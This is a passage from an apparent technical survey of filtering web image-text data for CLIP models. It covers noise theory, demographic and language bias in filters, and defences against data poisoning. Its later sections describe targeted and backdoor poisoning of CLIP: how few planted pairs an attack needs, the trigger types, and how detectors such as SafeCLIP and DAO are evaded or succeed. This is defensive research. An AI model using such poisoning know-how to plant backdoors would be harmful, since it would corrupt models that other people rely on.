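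The turning points probably come later in a larger pool. Contrastive training compares every image with other texts, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues calculate that the half-life grows in proportion to pool size. DatologyAI's result is consistent with this, since its filtered model saw each pair at least 16 times and was still well ahead on classification.

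Goyal and colleagues used one batch size throughout, and they don't know whether their fitted values would hold for a pool a hundred times larger. The formula did predict the accuracy of models that other researchers had trained on up to 34 billion examples.

Studies of text-only language models have found a similar trade-off between quality and quantity. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best fraction of data to keep grew as compute to the power 0.14 on one collection of web text and 0.25 on another, so ten times more compute would raise it by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.8. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) estimates how long a model must train on raw web text before it overtakes the best result from a filtered dataset. Its fits predict that this eventually happens in every case except some with an 80-million-parameter model, but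 many of the crossing points are extrapolations beyond the training runs.

### A theory of why filtering helps

*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) analyzes mathematically how mismatched pairs affect a simplified version of CLIP. In the paper's model, every image and every text is a linear function of hidden content, plus random noise. The image and text share that content in a matched pair and have unrelated content in a mismatched one. The encoders are also linear, and the error is how far the directions they learn are from the true ones.

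If n is the number of pairs and η is the share that match, the error depends on them as follows:

| Training data | Error is proportional to |
|---|---|
| All n pairs | 1 / (η√n) |
| Only the matched pairs, picked by a perfect filter | 1 / √(ηn) |

The model learns from the average relation between images and texts. Mismatched pairs add nothing to that average on balance, so they reduce the signal to η times its full strength. The random variation in the average is still proportional to 1/√n, and dividing it by the signal gives the first formula, 1/(η√n). A perfect filter leaves only ηn pairs, but it restores the signal to full strength.

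If a quarter of n raw pairs match, the error without filtering is four times that of n clean pairs, and a perfect filter reduces it to twice that of n clean pairs. Matching the accuracy of a clean dataset would therefore take 16 times as many raw pairs without the filter and 4 times as many with it.

No one has a perfect filter, so Pareek and colleagues analysed one that learns from the same noisy data:

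1. Train a first model on half of the pairs.
2. Use it to score the other half, and keep the pairs above a threshold.
3. Train a second model on the pairs that remain.

With the best threshold, the second model's error is at most about 1/√(ηn), as good as with the perfect filter up to constant factors. When very few pairs match, the similarity filter can do better than the perfect one, and the error stops depending on η. This is because some mismatched pairs fit by luck. For example, a caption about a dog on a beach may be paired with a different picture of a dog on a beach. The perfect filter discards this pair because the caption came from elsewhere, but the similarity filter keeps it, and the model can learn from it.

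With r hidden dimensions, this second effect dominates when η is below roughly 1/r², which is about 6% for four dimensions. The results also require the amount of data, n, to be at least proportional to 1/η². Pareek and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 10 million artificial pairs. For real data, they cite Fang and colleagues, who found that as the share of clean pairs shrank, accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without it.

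The theory explains why removing random mismatches helps, but it doesn't predict Goyal and colleagues' observation that an unfiltered pool overtakes a filtered one after long training. The likely reason is that real low-scoring pairs, unlike random mismatches, include correct captions about small objects and captions that are half right, and a model can learn from both. The theory also leaves out errors that follow a pattern and so don't average out, such as "add to basket" beside pictures of shoes.

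### When a little noise helps

In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did the reverse of filtering and swapped up to 30% of the captions in CLIP training data to test the effect of mismatches. They trained a ResNet-50 image encoder on YFCC-15M, a Flickr collection, and a ViT-B/16 on YFCC-15M combined with Conceptual 12M. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

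| Captions swapped | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 45.4% |
| 5% | 30.9% | 44.1% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| 30% | 26.5% | 38.6% |

Accuracy fell at every step, and the first 5% of swaps reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy more than the last 10% did. Before any swaps, about 40% of the pairs in YFCC-15M were already mismatched, according to a hand check by Udandarao and colleagues.

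The result was different when Chen and colleagues gave the models labelled examples of new tasks. They froze each image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output for 14 tasks, including identifying flowers, food and aircraft. On average, encoders trained with 5% or 10% of captions swapped did slightly better than those trained without swaps, but more noise made them worse. The benefit shrank when Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), reported the same pattern.

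Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the encoder spreads its information over different directions of the embedding. They measured each direction's share of the total, p₁ to p_D, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0.94 when one of four directions has a 70% share and the others have 10% each, and 1.39 when all four have 25%. A few swapped captions raised H, so the encoder was using more directions, which may give a new classifier more information to use. More noise raised H further but lowered accuracy, probably because the extra directions encoded the wrong captions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the spread causes the change in accuracy.

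*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) reports similar evidence for diffusion models, which generate images step by step from random noise, guided by a text or a label. Corrupting a small share of those texts or labels during pretraining improved the models, both before and after researchers adapted them to new tasks. Because the researchers added the errors deliberately, the experiments don't show how CLIP filtering affects image generators, but they suggest that removing every mismatch isn't necessary.

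These results don't justify leaving a web crawl unfiltered. The gains came from small amounts of added noise, and with CLIP they appeared only when the model was given labelled examples of its new task. Even 5% of extra mismatches made zero-shot performance worse.

### Accuracy on shifted images

A model may do well on ordinary photographs and fail on sketches or unusual views of the same objects. Researchers call such images shifted, because they differ systematically from the data used to train or tune the model. Filtering usually raises accuracy on shifted images, but models that do better on ordinary images tend to do better on shifted ones too. Evidence that filtering makes a model more robust would require a larger gain on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

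DataComp includes six distribution-shifted variants of ImageNet. For the small pool, the table gives Gadre and colleagues' results on all the pairs and Zhang and colleagues' results on the pairs that were still online.

| Filter | Pairs available | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 million | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| LAION's rule | 12.8 million | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Basic rules | 12.8 million | 3.8% | 4.3% |
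| CLIP score | 12.8 million | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| CLIP score | 9.96 million | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| LEMoN | 9.96 million | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The shifted sets have higher scores partly because several of them have fewer classes to choose from. Applying the CLIP filter to the full pool raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points and shifted accuracy by 2.2. A straight line through the unfiltered and CLIP-filtered results predicts the other four to within about 0.3 points. LEMoN is furthest above the line, but a difference that small could easily be chance. On these figures, the filters improved shifted accuracy about as much as expected from their ImageNet gains, though models this weak are only a rough guide to larger ones.

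Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on filtered CIFAR-10 data and also tested them on copies of the test images with 19 kinds of damage. When less than 60% of the training data remained, LEMoN's selection gave better results on the damaged images than CLIP similarity did. But it also gave better accuracy on the undamaged images once the filter had removed more than 30% of the data, so the results on damaged images don't show a separate gain in robustness.

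Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a separate effect. They trained classifiers on ImageNet using the encoders from the swapped-caption experiment, then tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of swapped captions grew, and it fell even at the 5% level, which had improved results on the 14 ordinary tasks. They conclude that noise in pretraining always harms performance on shifted data.

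This could mean that removing mismatches makes a model more robust. It could also reflect the drop in zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet itself at 5%, since the altered images are versions of ImageNet and the 14 ordinary tasks are unrelated to it. A fairer test would compare each model's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals.

### When the same model filters and grades

Researchers sometimes use CLIP similarity to evaluate a filtered dataset or a model trained on it. If they also used the same CLIP model to filter the data, the evaluation counts that model's mistakes as improvements.

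Suppose each pair's score is the sum of how well the pair matches and an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the top 30% raises the average score by 1.64, but the average match quality rises by only 0.82. The other half of the gain in score comes from keeping pairs that the scorer overrates. A second scorer with unrelated errors would show a gain of 0.82. Another CLIP model trained on similar web data would probably share some of the first scorer's errors and show a gain between 0.82 and 1.64.

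CLIP filters favour captions that name several objects, so a captioning model trained on filtered data may learn to list objects. Its CLIPScore would then be higher, whether or not people find the captions better. An image generator could similarly raise its CLIPScore by printing its prompt inside the picture.

Tests with human labels avoid this circularity, but they can miss gaps that the filter passes on. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that a dataset selected by a pretrained model reflects that model's limits and biases as well as its abilities. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, is worse at retrieving recent material. If it gives low scores to correct captions about a new product or event, the next model will be trained on fewer of them, and a benchmark made of older photographs won't reveal the loss. The same can happen with a language or region that the filter handles badly.

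Nicolicioiu and colleagues also point out that filtering with a pretrained model passes on some of what that model learned from its own training data, so the gain doesn't come only from using the new data more efficiently.

A fair evaluation needs some evidence independent of the filter. People can check a random sample of kept and dropped pairs without seeing the scores, and they can test the trained models on human-labeled data that includes images newer than the data the filter was trained on.

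## Which people, languages and subjects are filtered out

A similarity filter removes some kinds of correct pairs more often than others. The scoring model learned which texts go with which images from its own training data, so it often gives correct pairs low scores when that data contained few examples of their subject or language.

Suppose a tenth of the correct pairs in a crawl are about subjects the scoring model handles poorly. Their similarity scores average 0.26, the other correct pairs average 0.30, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold of 0.28 keeps only 31% of the pairs about those subjects but 69% of the others, so the first group's share of the correct pairs falls from 10% to 4.7%. If someone trains a model on the filtered data and uses it to filter the next crawl, it may score those subjects lower still. The effect of the first round of filtering is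 well documented, but the effect of the second is an inference.

### The audit of DataComp's CLIP filter

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues scored DataComp's small pool of 12.8 million pairs with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%. The pool has no record of who appears in the pictures or wrote the texts, so they inferred this in several ways:

- They searched the texts for words about identity, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "Latina".
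- They ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face.
- They compared the CLIP embeddings of those faces with embeddings of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race.
- They detected the language of 100,000 texts, and traced websites to countries by their domain endings and server addresses.

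The table shows the share of pairs that passed. The figures marked "about" follow from others that Hong and colleagues report.

| Group | Passed the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English text | 48% |
| Text in all other languages | about 20% |
| One face, labelled male by Rekognition | about 29% |
| One face, labelled female by Rekognition | about 25% |
| One face, closest to Black men | 35% |
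| One face, closest to Black women | 29% |

Language made the largest difference. English rose from 36% of the pool to about 57% of what remained after filtering. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and languages rarer in the pool generally passed less often.

The gap between men and women was much smaller, but it widened an existing imbalance. Before filtering, the pool had 42% more images with a male-labelled face than with a female-labelled one, and afterwards it had 64% more. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification. Among the youngest people, female-labelled images were more common and passed the filter more often, while above the age of 20 the reverse was true.

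Race did not follow the same pattern. Images closest to Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by those closest to Latino, White and Asian faces. White faces made up two thirds of these images but had the second-lowest pass rate. The method used to identify race was also less reliable for some groups. It was correct for 91% of test faces overall, but for only 65% of Latino women.

Texts containing the words "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "homosexual" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than texts containing other identity words. Pass rates also followed gender stereotypes. Texts containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, as did texts containing "queen" or "valentines" when they also mentioned women.

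Websites from non-Western countries generally had lower pass rates too. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the gap between countries shrank and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, so language explains part of the difference.

Hong and colleagues did not check whether the captions in the removed pairs matched their images. A group could have a low pass rate because the websites that show it have worse alt-text, and they say their results don't prove that identity itself caused the removal. The case for unfair removal is therefore strongest for language, because other researchers changed the language of the captions and rescored the same images.

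### Harmful content that passed

DataComp's builders ran filters for sexual and toxic material before anyone applied CLIP. To see what remained, Hong and colleagues looked up website categories for about 400,000 pairs. They found 4,104 pairs from sites categorised as pornographic, violent or extremist. Of these, 1,038 (about 25%) passed the CLIP filter, which is not far below the rate for all pairs.

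They then read the texts of the 4,104 pairs. Of the 211 with sexually explicit text, 11 passed the filter. This scales to about 350,000 pairs in the full pool of 12.8 billion, a rough estimate because it rests on only 11 cases. The true number is probably higher, since they read only English text from sites already categorised as unsafe and did not examine the images. Some explicit texts contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl", so the pairs might include child abuse material. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found thousands of such images in it.

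A similarity score can't filter out explicit content, because an explicit text that accurately describes an explicit picture is a match. The score also doesn't measure who owns a picture. Stock photo sites, whose pictures are usually for sale, had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 points above the next.

### Scoring captions before and after translation

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested how much a caption's language affects whether a filter keeps its image. They translated all the captions in DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs into English with NLLB, a model that covers 200 languages. They then scored each image with both its original and its translated caption, using the public version of Fang and colleagues' data filtering network.

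About a third of the captions were originally in English. These made up 58% of the top-scoring 20% when the network scored the original captions, but 43% when it scored the translations. The two selections shared only about two thirds of their images, which means that many images missed the first selection because of the language of their captions.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on each selection. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst region in GeoDE, a set of photographs of common objects from six world regions.

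| Training data | ImageNet | Retrieval | GeoDE, worst region | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best English-only selection | 28.3% | 27.8% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Top 20% by original caption | 31.6% | 28.2% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 30.4% | 26.8% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Top 20% by translated caption | 32.9% | 29.6% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Both top-20% selections together | 33.6% | 30.1% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

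Translating the captions after filtering made every result worse, so the benefit comes from letting different pairs through the filter. Translation also introduces some errors. NLLB misidentified a Romanian advertisement for a double bed as Catalan and translated part of it as "Bedroom floor Bastide L140K, married".

Including more foreign material did not lower scores on standard benchmarks in this experiment, even though ImageNet's pictures come mostly from North America and Western Europe. When training ran ten times longer, the combined selection reached 45.6% on ImageNet, compared with 42.3% for the top 20% by original caption.

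When Nguyen and colleagues compared the top 30% of each ranking, translating captions before scoring them raised GeoDE accuracy in all six regions. The gain was largest in Africa, at 5.5 points, although few of the added captions were in African languages. Accuracy also rose for every income group in Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household items from around the world.

### Effects on regions and incomes

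Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured what a model loses when it is trained without non-English text. They trained versions of SigLIP on 10 billion examples each from a Google collection, using English pairs only, pairs in all languages, or pairs in all languages with the text translated into English.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
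| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption, MS-COCO | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The English-only model did best on the two standard tests and worst on the other two. It misclassified the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, it recognised 62.4% of items from the richest homes and 29.9% from homes with a monthly income below $200. Training on translated global data narrowed that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so most of the gap has other causes.

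Dropping a language entirely is harsher than giving its pairs low similarity scores. But the pattern remained when Pouget and colleagues first used a similarity model trained on global data to remove about 60% of the pairs.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of 5 billion English pairs from a pool of 100 billion pairs, one selected by OpenAI's CLIP model ViT-L/14 and the other at random. The model trained on the CLIP-selected set did better on Western-oriented tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. Both sets were in English, so the worse results on cultural diversity can't come only from excluding other languages.

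### Newer subjects

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, so its training data has no images of products launched in 2024, and a correct caption that names one may score low. Nicolicioiu and colleagues noted a weakness at retrieving recent material, which is consistent with this but doesn't show how many correct recent pairs fall below a filter's threshold.

In Hong and colleagues' audit of DataComp, by contrast, newer image addresses passed the filter slightly more often. They dated each address by when the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, first recorded it. They found dates for 23% of a million pairs, and the comparison covers addresses first recorded between 2010 and 2024.

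However, a web address can be much newer than the subject of its image. A stock photograph of a dog uploaded in 2021 counts as recent, although CLIP's training data includes many pictures of dogs. Newer websites may also have better alt-text. Bias against new subjects is likely, but its size is unknown. Dataset builders could measure it by comparing scores for correctly captioned pictures of things that first appeared before and after the scoring model's training cutoff.

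### Balancing by topic

MetaCLIP, a family of models from Meta, avoids the scoring model altogether. Its builders choose pairs by the topics their texts mention, following OpenAI's outline of how it collected CLIP's data. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe the method:

1. Compile about 500,000 entries from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary of concepts.
2. Find every entry that appears in each alt-text.
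3. Count how many texts in the pool match each entry.
4. Keep every pair that matches a rare entry, and only a random share of pairs that match common ones.

If c is an entry's count and t is the cutoff between rare and common, the chance of selection through that entry is

p = min(1, t/c)

A pair gets one chance for each entry it matches, so its overall chance of staying is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

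With a cutoff of 20,000, an entry that matches 2 million texts gives each of them a 1% chance of being kept, and one that matches 400,000 gives each a 5% chance. A text that matches both entries is kept about 6% of the time. If it also mentions the kiji, a Japanese pheasant, it is always kept as long as fewer than 20,000 texts name the bird.

Topic balancing protects rare subjects but doesn't check the images, so if a web page attaches the word "kiji" to a company logo, the method always keeps that pair. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) makes a related criticism, that balancing captions doesn't ensure balanced images when web captions describe their images poorly. It adds a second step that groups the images by appearance and balances the groups too, but this step doesn't test whether each text fits its image either.

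Chuang and colleagues extended the method to more than 300 languages. According to a presentation of *MetaCLIP 2*, the resulting dataset has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English. The table compares models trained on the English pairs alone with models trained on the whole dataset.

| Model and data | Training examples | ImageNet | Landmarks worldwide | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
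| ViT-L/14, English | 13 billion | 79.5% | not given | not given |
| ViT-L/14, worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% | not given | not given |
| ViT-H/14, English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-H/14, worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-H/14, worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |

With the same amount of training, the larger model scored about a point lower on ImageNet and 13 points higher on landmarks when it used worldwide data. The ImageNet drop disappeared only when it also trained on 2.3 times as many examples. Recognition of household items hardly changed. These results show the effect of adding languages but don't compare topic balancing with a similarity filter on the same pool.

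### Separate thresholds for each group

A dataset builder using a similarity filter can set a different threshold for each language. LAION did a crude version of this, with one threshold for English and another for all other languages. Keeping a fixed fraction of the pairs in each language, such as the top 30%, would preserve the mix of languages but let in too many bad pairs where most alt-text is poor. A small labelled sample in each language would give better thresholds.

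Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't help if the scoring model ranks the pairs badly. If the model can't process Tamil, its top 30% of Tamil pairs may be little better than a random 30%. The captions need to be translated or scored with a multilingual model before a threshold is applied. A multilingual scorer isn't necessarily much worse in English. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), a multilingual CLIP model was second only to Apple's English-only model in agreement with human ratings of English captions, and beat it on several measures.

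It is unclear how much per-language similarity thresholds would reduce scores on standard benchmarks, because the filtering experiments above applied the same threshold to every language. The closest evidence concerns MetaCLIP's cutoff t, which applies to the number of texts, not to similarity. A cutoff suited to English is too high for a language with few pairs, because even that language's common words then count as rare. Chuang and colleagues therefore set each language's cutoff so that rare entries supply about 6% of its matches, as in English. With a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%, still below the 67.5% of an English-only model. Accuracy on a translated ImageNet stayed at 31.5%.

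Another option is to repeat data in rare languages more often. Seven languages, including Maori and Telugu, together made up 0.8% of the training data, and Wang and colleagues raised each of them to 1%. Results improved markedly in those languages and fell slightly in the common ones.

Separate thresholds are harder to justify for gender or race, because the dataset's builder would first have to guess these for everyone pictured and would get some wrong.

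### Unfiltered data first

The third response is to train on all the data and specialise later. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated global data for five sixths of its training run, then only on English pairs. They also tried mixing in extra English data from the start.

| Training | ImageNet | Landmarks worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
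| Equal mix of the two throughout | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| Global only | 68.2% | 49.5% |

Finishing training on English data restored the ImageNet score but lost most of the gain on landmarks. The equal mix kept most of that gain and lost less than a point on ImageNet, so it looks like the better compromise for a general model. Finishing on English takes less compute if someone already has a global model, because a short final stage is enough.

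The benefit of unfiltered data grows with scale. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of different image-text pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion without training for longer, their largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%, while its accuracy at naming the country where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, given ten examples per country, rose from 40.9% to 46.3%.

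Common practice has changed less than these results might suggest. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists language filtering, which keeps only captions in a target language, as a typical step in building a CLIP dataset. The filter takes little compute and improves scores on ImageNet and MS-COCO, so a team that reports only those two benchmarks has little reason to drop it.

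## Detecting pairs mismatched on purpose

The mismatched pairs described so far got into datasets by accident, but people can also put wrong pairs on the web deliberately, so that a model trained on them learns a particular false link. This is called data poisoning. A targeted attack is meant to make the model mislabel one chosen image, while a backdoor attack is meant to make it mislabel any image that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model handles all other images normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem.

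An attacker can compromise a model by planting very few mismatched pairs. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) cites earlier tests on CLIP in which poisoning 0.0001% of the training data was enough for a targeted attack and 0.01% was enough for a backdoor. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, those shares are 3 and 300 pairs. Attacks on image classifiers trained on labelled pictures usually have to poison 1% to 10% of the data, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025). Many of the backdoors in these two papers needed about 0.1%, so 0.01% is near the low end.

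### How planted pairs differ from accidental ones

Accidental mismatches mostly cancel out in training, but planted pairs all pull the model towards the same false link. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, express this through the average change that a group of n pairs makes to the model's weights. If gᵢ is the change caused by pair i, the squared length of the average is

|ḡ|² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ

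Suppose every change has length 1. The average of n changes also has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only about 1/√n if they point in unrelated directions, because the dot products between different changes then average out to about zero. 300 planted pairs therefore have about 17 times the effect of 300 accidental ones.

A detector also has to find nearly all the planted pairs. Missing a tenth of the accidental mismatches in a web crawl does little harm, but a tenth of the planted pairs may be enough for the attack to work. In one test by Li and colleagues, a filter removed 91% of the planted pairs, yet the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% before filtering.

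Planted pairs are also too rare to find by checking a sample. If 300 of 3 million pairs are planted, a random sample of 250 has only about a 2.5% chance of containing one. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the clean pairs would flag about 30,000, a hundred for every planted pair. Dataset builders therefore usually have to delete flagged pairs without reviewing them and lose some good data.

### Training differently on trusted and doubtful pairs

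SafeCLIP, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced, uses similarity scores during training to decide which pairs the model may learn from as pairs. An ordinary CLIP model is no use for this once it has trained on the poisoned data. With 0.01% of the data planted, one pass was enough to make the planted pairs' scores indistinguishable from the clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore starts more cautiously:

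1. Train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on texts alone for five passes. A picture of a cat moves closer to other cats, and a text about planes moves closer to other texts about planes. Nothing yet links the picture to its text.
2. Train on all the pairs once in the usual way, but with each adjustment to the weights about a hundredth of its normal size. This roughly lines up large groups of images with the texts that describe them.
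3. Compute every pair's cosine similarity and fit the scores with two bell curves, much as NCR does with losses. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve are trusted, and the rest are doubtful.
4. Use ordinary contrastive training on the trusted pairs. For the doubtful pairs, continue to train on the images and the texts separately.
5. After each pass, score the pairs again and enlarge the trusted group by one percentage point of the dataset.

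Step 2 needs careful control. On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 0.09% of the planted pairs ended up in the trusted group after one gentle pass. Without that pass, 12.3% did, because the model had not yet aligned images with texts. After two passes, 6.8% did, because the model had begun to learn the false links.

Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on the full Conceptual Captions dataset with 0.05% or 0.15% of the data planted, depending on the attack. Without a defence, the five attacks succeeded between 58% and 100% of the time. With SafeCLIP, four never succeeded and the fifth succeeded 0.3% of the time. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.4% to 18.2%, but the average over ten tasks rose by 0.9 points. Training took about 30% longer.

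Despite these results, the initial split is imprecise. It put only 17.8% of Conceptual Captions in the trusted group, so more than 80% of the clean pairs began as doubtful. SafeCLIP can tolerate this because it still learns from the doubtful images and texts, and moves more pairs into the trusted group as training continues. Deleting the doubtful pairs instead would remove most of the dataset.

SafeCLIP also has trouble when more of the data is planted. When planted pairs made up 0.5% of the data, Yang and colleagues could not separate most of them after the warm-up. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) say in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that at this rate SafeCLIP treats more than 70% of the clean data as risky, which harms the model's performance.

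### Looking for isolated embeddings

Huang and colleagues let the model learn the false link first, and then look for the traces it leaves. A model trained on poisoned data places images with the trigger in a region of their own, far from other images. Because these images are so rare, a random batch of data contains few of them or none, so each one's nearest neighbours are mostly ordinary pairs a long way off. The method works as follows:

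1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute their image and text embeddings.
3. For each image, find the 16 nearest embeddings in the batch and record the distance to the sixteenth.
4. Find the same distance for each of those 16 neighbours, and compare.
5. Remove the pairs whose images are most isolated compared with their neighbours, and train a new model on the rest.

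The simplest version of the comparison in step 4 is

score(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d(q) / d(o)

Here q is the image, o runs over its k nearest neighbours, and d is the distance from a point to its own k-th neighbour. If the image's sixteenth neighbour is 0.9 away and each neighbour's own sixteenth neighbour is 0.45 away, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Huang and colleagues filtered with a version called DAO, which also adjusts each ratio for how quickly the number of points around the neighbour grows with distance. LEMoN's neighbour score, by contrast, measures whether similar images have similar captions.

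The test data was the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs still online, with between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data planted. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO's AUROC on ten attacks ranged from 97.1% to almost 100%. For seven of the nine attacks with a reported figure, a threshold that caught 95% of the planted pairs flagged fewer than 0.4% of the clean ones. In the worst case, it flagged 11.5%.

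Detection depends heavily on the choice of encoder. With ViT-B/16, AUROC ranged from 70.8% to 98.2%, and catching 95% of the planted pairs meant also flagging between 7% and 80% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model even if the final model will use another encoder.

The number of neighbours also matters when planted pairs are common. If 10% of the data is planted, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 planted pairs, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a planted image may also be planted, and the image no longer looks isolated. DAO's AUROC fell to 64.9% in this setting. Using 256 neighbours restored it to almost 100%.

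Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new models. They also ran SafeCLIP on the same poisoned data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Trigger or target | Share planted | No defence | SafeCLIP | DAO filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small visible patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight distortion | 0.1% | 83.8% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
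| Faint overlay | 0.1% | 75.9% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, each with its own target | 0.1% | 74.7% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| One chosen image | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SafeCLIP did far worse here than in its developers' tests. The last row exaggerates the difference because it covers an attack on a single image, which can only succeed or fail, while Yang and colleagues used 16 images. But SafeCLIP also failed to stop several backdoors that it had almost eliminated in the original tests, so its protection seems to depend on details of the set-up.

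Removing a tenth of the data lowered ImageNet accuracy, which started between 16% and 17%, by at most one percentage point. When Huang and colleagues combined the two defences, retraining on filtered data and also training on images and texts separately, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and accuracy rose to between 17.4% and 17.9%.

Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. But before scoring, someone has to train a model on the suspect data, which took roughly 100 GPU hours, and the final model has to be trained separately afterward.

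### Accidental pairs that act like planted ones

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without planting any mismatched pairs. The most isolated images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had put in place of pictures whose captions were still in the dataset. These mismatches were accidental, and they help explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

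The detector also found 798 similar images with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Nobody seems to have planted them, and the caption apparently fits. But they make up about 0.03% of the dataset, more than some attacks need. Huang and colleagues found a pattern that made their own model link 92.4% of ImageNet test images to this caption. A similar pattern worked on 98.9% with a public model trained on Conceptual 12M.

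To check that such a pattern can't be found for any caption, the researchers repeated the search with a caption about a great white shark. The two patterns they found worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. This supports the idea of an accidental backdoor. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the cake search started from a cake picture and the shark search from random values. Repetition can evidently create a backdoor whether or not anyone intended it, so removing near-duplicates also helps with security.

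### Comparisons from 2026

Two papers from 2026 compared these methods with plain CLIP similarity. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted mismatched pairs in 0.5% of Conceptual Captions, using nine kinds of attack. Their method, CASCADE, first uses a captioning model to predict the text embedding each image should have, and picks out the 100 pairs whose actual text fits the image much worse than that prediction. It then removes doubtful pairs whose texts resemble those of the 100. The table gives averages over the nine attacks.

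| Method | AUROC | Clean pairs lost when removing every planted pair | Attack success afterwards | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| CLIP similarity | 96.1% | 45.8% | not given | not given |
| DAO | 92.9% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 56.1% |
| CASCADE | 98.7% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 58.2% |

CLIP similarity had a higher AUROC than DAO but discarded almost six times as many clean pairs. AUROC averages over all the planted pairs, so a few with high similarity scores hardly change it. But removing those few requires a threshold that also removes nearly half the clean data. AUROC is therefore a poor measure of protection against poisoning.

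Chen and colleagues also report detection results for SafeCLIP, but several are identical to those of Huang and colleagues even though the poisoning rates differ, so the results can't count as an independent test.

Li and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks in 19 set-ups, including some on models that answer questions about images. Their method, TraceGuard, looks for signs that a group of pairs is teaching the model the same thing, such as an unusual phrase recurring beside unrelated images. It ranks the pairs by several such signs and removes groups that stand out on more than one.

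| Method | Planted pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 36.5% | 4.6% |
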